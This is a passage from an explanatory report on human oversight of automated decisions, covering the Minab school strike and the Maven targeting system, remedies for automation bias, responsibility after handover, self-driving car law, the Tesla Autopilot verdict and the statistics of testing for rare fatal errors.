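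Green also points to working conditions, saying that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). CNN's figures are almost the same (Yeung, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, 2026).

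Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reported that the investigators said US forces had acted recklessly.

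The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. But Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them as of 23 October.

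#### What officials have said anonymously

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from people who would not give their names. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary finding said that Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). People involved in the internal review later gave Bloomberg a fuller account, which EconoTimes summarises:

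- Military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.
- The Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff to choose targets, included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day.
- Some Central Command staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.
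- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

Three sources told CNN that the platform the military used to develop targets had repeatedly flagged the intelligence as old and in need of checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

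Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about one every three minutes since the war began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Planners had prepared some of these targets over several years, so the average does not mean that each got only three minutes of work. But Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The time saved helps reviewers only if they can spend it checking the targets, and nobody has reported that they did.

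#### The dispute over AI's role

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software had contributed to the mistake. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

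Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, blamed the strike on a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He told The Intercept (2026) that targeters often work with old imagery, and that an image is only the starting point for their checks. On this view, the same strike could have happened without automation.

Bryant may well be right about the cause, but his argument doesn't rule out that the software contributed. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, a person approved the strike and Maven also made a wrong record look like a fresh recommendation. Checking the recommendation against the military's own database would not have revealed the error, because both relied on the same entry. An officer would have needed a source outside that database, such as a recent image or a local map, and the specialists most likely to look for one were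 not there.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) disputes the claim by defenders of such systems that they make targeting more accurate. She describes a 2019 US strike in Syria in which the ground commander called in an attack on a vehicle that Maven's software had detected and human observers had missed. Two men died. A third survived and said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

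#### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company behind Maven, have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Analysts get more information from public sources, and staff must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

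The public sources are probably the most valuable addition, because they give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the military's database. Adding more flags may help less, because if CNN's sources are right, the old platform already gave the necessary warning and people went ahead anyway. Maven also still can't correct an outdated entry in the database, so the same error could reappear in the next list. The military has published no test of whether its staff now catch more wrong targets.

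### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to ask the reviewer to decide before she sees the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People also liked them less, so staff may look for ways around them.

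An ambulance service could have its call-taker choose an urgency band before seeing the tool's, with a clinician settling any large difference. This takes a few extra seconds, but it also keeps the call-taker in practice and gives the service a record of how accurate people are without the tool. The service needs that record to know whether call-takers should be overruling the tool. Other designs can work too. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the radiologists could see the software's score and still found more cancers.

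Showing the age and source of the data would help a reviewer who would otherwise assume that a record is current, but the evidence that this is enough is poor. Nurses in the Ohio State experiment largely ignored the notes beside a wrong prediction, and officials in Minab reportedly ignored explicit warnings. A stronger safeguard would block the action until a named person confirms the record from a second source. The designer has to reserve this block for critical decisions and set the age limit carefully. If most records trigger the block, staff will confirm them without checking, just as they learn to dismiss frequent false alarms.

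A deployer can directly measure how often a reviewer catches errors by planting outputs that it knows to be wrong, as long as it withdraws each one before anyone acts on it. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners examine. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 28 and 54 percent. Telling her the answer right after each test also gives her the feedback that Berger and colleagues found promising. Real cases seldom provide it. For example, an officer who accepts a low risk rating for a woman may never learn that she was later attacked in another town.

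The measured catch rate will probably be too high if planted test cases are common. In an experiment on searching images, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one in 100 did. The deployer should keep planted cases rare or treat the measured rate as an upper limit.

Planted errors don't measure *w*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The deployer can measure it by having a senior colleague recheck every output the reviewer overturned. In the 2 percent example, that would mean rechecking only 178 of every 10,000 outputs.

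Requiring a minimum time per case has weaker support. One group in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had to wait, but a delay doesn't force anyone to think, and a reviewer can open a file and look at her phone. In an emergency, the delay could be fatal. A minimum time is more useful for planning how many reviewers are needed. If a proper check takes ten minutes and 120 cases arrive each day, the deployer needs 20 hours of reviewing a day, which is more than one person can do.

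The evidence that reviewers need authority to stop the system comes from failures. Nurses in Arkansas could see that the care hours were wrong but had no power to change them. Security staff in Baltimore County cancelled the gun alert, but this did not stop the police. A reviewer's objection should halt the action at once, without a manager's agreement, and objecting should take no more paperwork than approving. Managers should judge an override by whether it was reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time, because many justified overrides will turn out to have been unnecessary.

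The Polish study shows that skill was lost, but it does not show that the obvious remedy, scheduled practice without the system, prevents the loss. Working without the software one day in ten would also deprive that day's patients of its help. Where the decision is critical, staff can instead practise on past cases, including some that the software got wrong.

A deployer can also divide the work between people and software so that nobody has to review a complete decision. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect was positive (+0.22), but far too uncertain to rely on. The approach still makes sense where either the person or the software can get information that the other lacks. For example, a call-taker can ask for a flat number.

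### Warning signs

The rate at which reviewers agree with software is hard to interpret alone, even though near-total agreement is the best-known sign that a review has become a formality. Spanish police, for example, kept about 95 percent of VioGén's ratings. If software is wrong 2 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 98 percent of cases. The reviewer in the earlier example, who makes the results worse, agrees in 98.2 percent, and one who approves everything agrees in 100 percent. Only a test with known errors can distinguish the perfect reviewer from the one who makes the results worse.

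Very short review times are easier to interpret, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. ProPublica (2023) reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered routine claims and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Even so, the doctors' review did not protect those patients from a wrong rejection.

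Other signs appear in records that most deployers already keep:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement stays the same after the software gets worse | The new errors are minor | Plant some of the new errors |
| One or two reviewers make nearly all the overrides | They get the hardest cases | Give several reviewers the same cases |
| Reviewers rarely open the underlying file | The summary contains everything they need | Plant errors that only the file reveals |
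| Overrides fall late in the shift | Easier cases arrive then | Plant the same kinds of error at different hours |
| The action goes ahead after an override | Someone with more information reversed it | Follow a sample of overrides to the end |

If a test confirms the problem, the deployer should stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard in the decision register. The decision then goes back to the grade it would have without a reviewer, and it needs another safeguard before the system continues to run.

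## Who is responsible after control passes back

A decision register names a responsible person for each decision, but that alone doesn't make it fair to blame them when something goes wrong. A nurse may have accepted a wrong recommendation that she could not check, and a driver may have taken the wheel of a car that was already about to crash. Philosophers, engineers and courts disagree about who should be held responsible in such cases.

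### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person could have known what the machine would do. That is less true of a system that changes its own behaviour as it learns. If the designer couldn't have predicted an action and the operator couldn't have prevented it, Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

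But a designer doesn't have to foresee a particular error to be responsible for releasing a system that will make some. The sorting tool in the ambulance example wrongly closes about one call a day. Nobody can predict which caller will suffer, but the company and the ambulance service can both work out that someone will, and they chose to accept that number of errors.

This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A patient may still die after a company has tested its tool thoroughly, published the error rate and fixed every fault it found. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) accept that it may be unfair to hold developers responsible for an accident if they exercised due diligence. They also discuss the view that a gap can be good because it spares individuals from unfair blame, but they reject this as a reason to leave responsibilities vague, which exposes the operator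 to blame and makes it harder to learn from accidents.

A gap in blame also need not leave the victim without money, provided the law allows liability without fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest person, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

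One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Even so, early headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, although its report also described problems throughout the system.

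Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, which points to the main difficulty in applying her idea. The operator closest to an accident may have had little control over it, or may have had plenty and used it badly. Someone has to find out which, because calling the operator a "moral crumple zone" doesn't settle it.

Blame can also extend beyond the operator. In Elish's other main example, Air France 447, the pilots took much of the early criticism, but a 2026 verdict, not yet final, found the airline and the manufacturer guilty of manslaughter.

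### The people who chose the arrangement

A third position is that designers and deployers remain responsible throughout, because they decided what the software would do and what the operator would have to catch. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes separate legal duties for each. The deployer would have to set up a workflow that people can manage and train them to handle failures, and the developer would have to show that the system is robust. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report problems.

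Htin builds these duties on the Learned Hand formula, an American test for negligence. A party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road costs $50 per car and saves one life for every 100,000 cars. If a court values the loss at $10 million, the expected benefit is $100 per car, and the manufacturer should have fitted the camera.

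Companies object that this reasoning has no limit, because after any crash a lawyer can think of one more feature that might have prevented it. If a court punishes a company that offered some assistance for not offering more, other companies may decide to offer none. Htin proposes protecting developers who follow a recognised standard. That gives developers certainty, but it protects everyone else only weakly if the standard is poor. Boeing, for example, relied on official guidance about pilots' reaction times that was not based on any studies.

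Responsibility can also become unclear within a company or its supply chain. One firm may collect the data, another train the model and a third write the alerts, and each can blame the others. Ryan and colleagues propose recording who is responsible for each task before release, then checking for tasks that are assigned to nobody, assigned to two parties, or not explained to the person responsible.

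### Five conditions for a fair transfer

Each position is right about some cases. To sort them, an investigator can check whether the operator had what she needed to do the task when it reached her:

| Condition | What the operator needs | A case where it was missing | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A signal that the task is now hers | The alert at Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact | Uber |
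| Time | Long enough to understand and act | The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most | The US Army |
| Information | Facts that would reveal the error | Three Mile Island's operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water | The plant's designers |
| Competence | Training and practice for this kind of failure | The pilots of Air France 447 had practised stalls only at low altitude | The airline and those who set its training rules |
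| Authority | The power to stop or change the result | Nurses in Arkansas could not alter the care hours | The state |

All five conditions are necessary. A nurse with a day to spare, all the facts and 20 years' experience still can't correct a decision she has no power to change. If any condition is missing, the task has not really passed to the operator, and whoever could have supplied that condition should be responsible for the result.

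*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and others. An overseer needs to understand the system, have the self-control to act on her judgement, be able to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The last condition is a useful addition, since a reviewer paid for each approval may meet every other condition and still approve cases without properly checking them. But the list doesn't mention advance notice or time to react, which often decide responsibility in driving cases.

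A human reviewer can lack the necessary information and competence even when conditions otherwise look favourable. Htin gives the example of software that finds tumours from patterns too subtle for human vision. A doctor asked to confirm such a finding from the same image may be unable to do so even with a whole afternoon to study it. The hospital could order a biopsy or a different scan, but it shouldn't record her signature as a check on the finding.

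### The operator who stops paying attention

One objection to this test is that it could excuse people who chose to remain uninformed. A driver who agreed to supervise her car and then looked at her phone lacked information because she chose not to watch the road. If that excused her, the most careless drivers would be the least to blame. The same objection applies to a doctor who had ten minutes to read a file and never opened it.

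The objection is correct about people who removed the condition themselves. The investigator therefore has to establish whether a condition was missing and, if so, why. A driver who could have seen the hazard by looking up had the information available, and she is responsible for not using it.

Agreeing to a task does less to make someone responsible for it, though, when hardly anyone could perform it. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. A contract doesn't help much, because signing it doesn't make someone able to watch an uneventful road for eight hours.

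A fair way to judge an operator would be to compare them with others in the same job. If one operator in 50 loses track of the road during a shift, the fault probably lies with that operator, but if 30 do, the company has designed a job that people fail at, and it should have found that out in a trial. Choosing to start a film is also different from letting one's attention drift. At Tempe, the operator made a choice that most people in her job would have known was wrong, and Uber had supervised her poorly, so both can be blamed without reducing the blame on either.

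### A formal account of human-in-the-loop systems

Chiodo and colleagues try to define the operator's role precisely using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. They use the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person.

A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A program that asks for an opinion and then ignores it has not asked a real question. This gives three arrangements, which the paper illustrates with a route planner:

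- **Trivial monitoring.** The program asks no real questions. It offers one route, and the driver can only accept it or stop the process. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, whose result doesn't depend on her.
- **Endpoint action.** The program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. It offers several routes, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
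- **Involved interaction.** The program asks more than one real question and computes between them, with no limit fixed in advance on how many. The driver helps decide the destination, the stops and the type of road as the plan develops. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

The distinction helps anyone checking a vendor's claim that a person is "in the loop". They can ask which of that person's answers would change the result. If none would, the person is a monitor, even if the system asks for many answers.

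Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it. Suppose a call-taker answers eight questions from the ambulance tool, and the tool assigns the wrong urgency band. Investigators can learn a good deal from the log of questions and answers about how the tool reached that band, but they may be unable to tell which answer, or which piece of software between the answers, was to blame. If the call-taker had only approved a finished band, investigators would learn almost nothing from the log about the tool's reasoning, but they would know exactly who approved the band.

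The paper gives three mathematical definitions but argues for the trade-off in words rather than proving it, so "unavoidable" is too strong. Investigators could rerun the tool with one answer changed at a time and see which change corrects the band. This won't settle every case, because two answers may be harmless separately but produce the wrong band together, and changing the third answer may lead the tool to ask a fourth question that the call-taker never heard. Rerunning the tool would still often show more than the log alone.

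The other side of the trade-off is weaker still, because monitoring makes it easy to identify a person but doesn't show that she was responsible. The person named on the approval may simply be whoever was in the crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using the operator as a scapegoat in this way.

Their main example also fits the theory awkwardly. They class Uber's test car as trivial monitoring, where the person can only stop the program. But if the person stops a car's driving program at 40 mph, someone still has to steer, whereas stopping a loan calculation leaves everybody where they were. They also write that the Uber operator bore both criminal and civil liability, which overlooks the company's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family.

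For cases where nobody can trace the cause, the paper cites English claims by workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after breathing asbestos fibres while working for several employers. No one could prove whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within three months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the negligent employers. Proportional shares look fairer to defendants, but they leave a victim without full compensation if one of the employers no longer exists.

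### British and German rules for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility in advance. It calls the person who sits where she could control an authorised self-driving car, but is not controlling it, the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she commits no offence because of how it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company responsible for the system, the "authorised self-driving entity". She remains responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children wear seat belts.

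When the car issues a transition demand, she keeps her immunity during the transition period and loses it when she takes control or the period runs out. The Act calls for a demand she can perceive and a period long enough for her to respond, which covers two of the five conditions. It also calls for the car to cope if she doesn't respond.

One difficult case is a driver who takes over in time, but only after the car has caused a problem, such as by turning the wrong way into a one-way street. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended protecting such a driver if she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would.

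Under a separate act of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for blame to be settled. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the whole 2024 Act into effect, so British drivers can't yet rely on the immunity.

Germany has had rules for this kind of car since 2017, and they leave more responsibility with the driver. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. She may turn her attention away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay. She must do so when the car signals her to, or when it should be obvious to her from the circumstances that the system can no longer handle the situation. For example, if other drivers are flashing their lights and swerving around her car, she must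 take over even if the car hasn't alerted her.

The injured person is well protected in Germany too. The vehicle's keeper is liable even if not at fault, up to a limit that the law doubled to €10 million for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving. The driver is also liable unless she can show that she wasn't at fault. She can use the car's records to do this, because the car must log when control passed between her and the system, when it signalled her to take over and when it had a technical fault. A 2021 law added rules for driverless vehicles, which require a person called the technical supervisor to be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

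Suppose a driver is reading a book on a motorway when her car asks her to take over, and four seconds later, as she is looking up, the car hits a road worker. In Britain she would still be within the transition period and immune. In Germany the outcome would depend on whether she reacted quickly enough and whether she should have noticed the roadworks sooner. The British rule is easier for her to understand in advance, but the German rule gives her a reason to check the road occasionally.

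### Benavides v. Tesla

Neither country's rules cover the most common arrangement, in which the driver is supposed to supervise the whole time, but an American jury had to decide such a case in 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

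*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was driving at 62 mph. Just over a minute before the crash, the car displayed a message that it would not brake while he was pressing the pedal. It later detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact.

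McGee met the five conditions far better than most of the operators in the earlier table. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He could have braked at any moment, and he testified that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs. He met the competence condition least well, because he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. If the inquiry ended with the driver, he would bear nearly all the blame.

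The case against Tesla concerned choices it had made earlier. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was meant only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on country roads like this one. In three months, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", which the car records when a driver repeatedly fails to pay attention. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this pattern but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

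On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It awarded compensatory damages of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the verdict-listing site Exlitem. Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

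Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

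In July business groups backed Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They objected to each of the three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They argued that none was standard in 2019 and that the braking could have caused other crashes by reacting to dangers that weren't there. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (about $128 million).

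Tesla's best argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. The jury had to decide whether he would have paid so little attention if he had been steering the car himself. It is plausible that he would have paid more, but nobody can prove it. The finding that both were responsible is much easier to defend than the exact split of 67 to 33, since no formula produced it and another jury could reasonably have chosen 80 to 20.

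### The EU's new product liability directive

The compensatory award against Tesla covered only the company's share of the victims' losses, 33 percent. Under European Directive 2024/2853, by contrast, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone can't reduce what it owes the victim because another person's carelessness contributed to the injury. It may try to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules it replaces still cover older products.

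If the car was defective, a bystander in the position of Benavides Leon's family could therefore claim the full loss from the manufacturer. The directive provides only for compensation, so it offers no equivalent of the $200 million. If the inattentive driver was the one injured, the court could reduce or refuse his compensation.

Under the directive, software is a product. A manufacturer stays responsible after the sale for defects within its control, including those caused by an update or by the lack of a necessary security update. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

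Under the directive, courts must presume that an AI system caused the harm if its complexity makes the link too hard for the victim to explain and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Htin mentions only the first of these two conditions.

The directive's larger limitation is that it covers only products. A hospital that gives a reviewer 1,000 files a day has not sold anyone a defective product, though its staffing may have caused a patient's death. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims against careless deployers depend mainly on each country's own law.

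### When a crash counts as the system's

Someone has to decide whether a crash counts as the machine's or the driver's before anyone argues about responsibility for it. A person may technically be driving at the moment of impact because the system steered towards a barrier and then switched off, or because the driver grabbed the wheel.

Tesla counts a crash as involving Full Self-Driving if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it. The US government's standing order on crash reporting uses 30 seconds. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal contrasted the two rules in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA and pointed out that dangerous behaviour by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a collision (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

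The choice can change a safety record considerably. Suppose a company's cars cover the same distance with the system on as with a person driving. Under the 30-second rule, 75 crashes count as the system's and 100 as the drivers'. In 15 of the 75, the driver had taken over between five and 30 seconds before impact. The five-second rule moves those 15 to the other column:

| Rule | Crashes counted as the system's | Crashes counted as the drivers' | Apparent advantage of the system |
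|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 75 | 100 | 25 percent fewer |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 115 | 48 percent fewer |

The cars and the crashes are the same in both rows. A longer window isn't necessarily more accurate. A driver may take over to leave the motorway and hit a kerb 25 seconds later entirely through her own fault. Even a 30-second window would miss a crash like that of Air France 447, which hit the sea more than four minutes after its autopilot switched off.

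No single cut-off can show who caused a crash. A company could instead publish, for each crash, how long the person had been in control, whether the system or the person ended the automated driving, and what alerts came first. Readers could then apply any cut-off they liked. NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and it doesn't collect the distances driven, which a fair comparison would need.

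### A model register entry

A register entry can keep the designer from leaving part of a handover without a responsible party, though it can't bind a court. This example entry is for a hypothetical car that drives itself on motorways and gives its driver ten seconds to take over. The decision is "return control to the driver", its grade is critical, and its trigger is any sign that the car is about to leave its operating limits. The fallback is to stop, on the hard shoulder if possible.

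| Stage | Who holds the driving task | What the driver must do | Who answers for a failure | What the car records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The manufacturer, through the system | Stay awake and in the seat | The manufacturer | System status and any faults |
| During the ten seconds | The manufacturer | Look up, find out what is wrong and prepare to drive | The manufacturer for the driving, and the driver if she ignores the demand | The time and type of each alert, and where she was looking |
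| When she takes over | The driver, once she steers or brakes deliberately with her eyes on the road | Drive | The driver, except for a danger she inherited and could not avoid | The moment of transfer and the car's speed and position |
| Just after she takes over | The driver, with emergency braking still on | Drive | The driver for her driving, and the manufacturer for the braking | Everything in the first 30 seconds |
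| If she does not respond | The manufacturer | Take over if she becomes able to | The manufacturer for how and where the car stops | The whole manoeuvre |

The entry should also name an employee, such as the head of vehicle safety, who reviews every crash that follows a handover and can suspend the feature. If it names only the manufacturer, each department may assume that another is reviewing the crashes.

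Before release, that employee can test the entry on people who have never seen the car. They should drive it in a simulator, receive a demand, and then say who was driving at each of several points. If many of them believe the car is still steering after it has handed over control, nobody is steering, and the design has to change whatever the manual says.

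## How much testing is needed to show that fatal errors are rare

The employee named in a register entry has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, often after a test in which nothing went wrong. That result is reassuring only if the system had enough chances to fail, which for rare errors can mean thousands or even billions of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

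(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that has completed 300 trials without a failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as one in 100.

To show that its sorting tool misses fewer than one cardiac arrest in 1,000, the ambulance service needs 3,000 arrests without a miss. At 20 arrests a day, that takes 150 days. The service receives 300,000 calls in that time, but a vendor who cites that total has only 3,000 relevant trials, because the other calls can't show whether the tool misses arrests. The service could avoid the wait by running the tool on recordings of past arrests, as long as the vendor didn't train the tool on them.

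A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is one in 3,000, three times better than the target, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 arrests without a miss. A longer test that allows a few misses is just as strict with bad tools but fairer to good ones:

| Misses allowed | Arrests needed | Days at 20 a day | Chance that a tool three times better than the target passes |
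|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150 | 37 percent |
| 1 | 4,750 | 238 | 53 percent |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315 | 65 percent |
| 5 | 10,500 | 525 | 86 percent |

The service has to choose a row before testing starts. If it moves down a row each time the tool misses an arrest, a bad tool gets several chances to pass.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and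 2015.

Most other questions take far more driving to answer. Showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. If the fleet is only 5 percent safer, it takes 215 billion. Far fewer miles are needed if the fleet is much safer. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have about an 87 percent chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in 580 million miles.

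Evidence about injuries also comes sooner than evidence about deaths, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that before release, no company could show by test driving alone that its cars killed fewer people.

### Driverless mileage in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered roughly the distance in that first calculation. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

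That doesn't settle whether fatal crashes are rare, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Instead, it combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injuries, and reports 95 percent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or three crashes instead of about 58. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

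The evidence is much weaker for some cities than for others. This table multiplies the company's mileage in each city by its estimate of the local human crash rate:

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious or fatal crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Chance that human drivers would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | Almost none |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
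| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | About 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | About 15 percent |

Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would also have had a clean record over that distance about one time in seven.

These are the company's own comparisons, though it publishes the data behind them. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found that the cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

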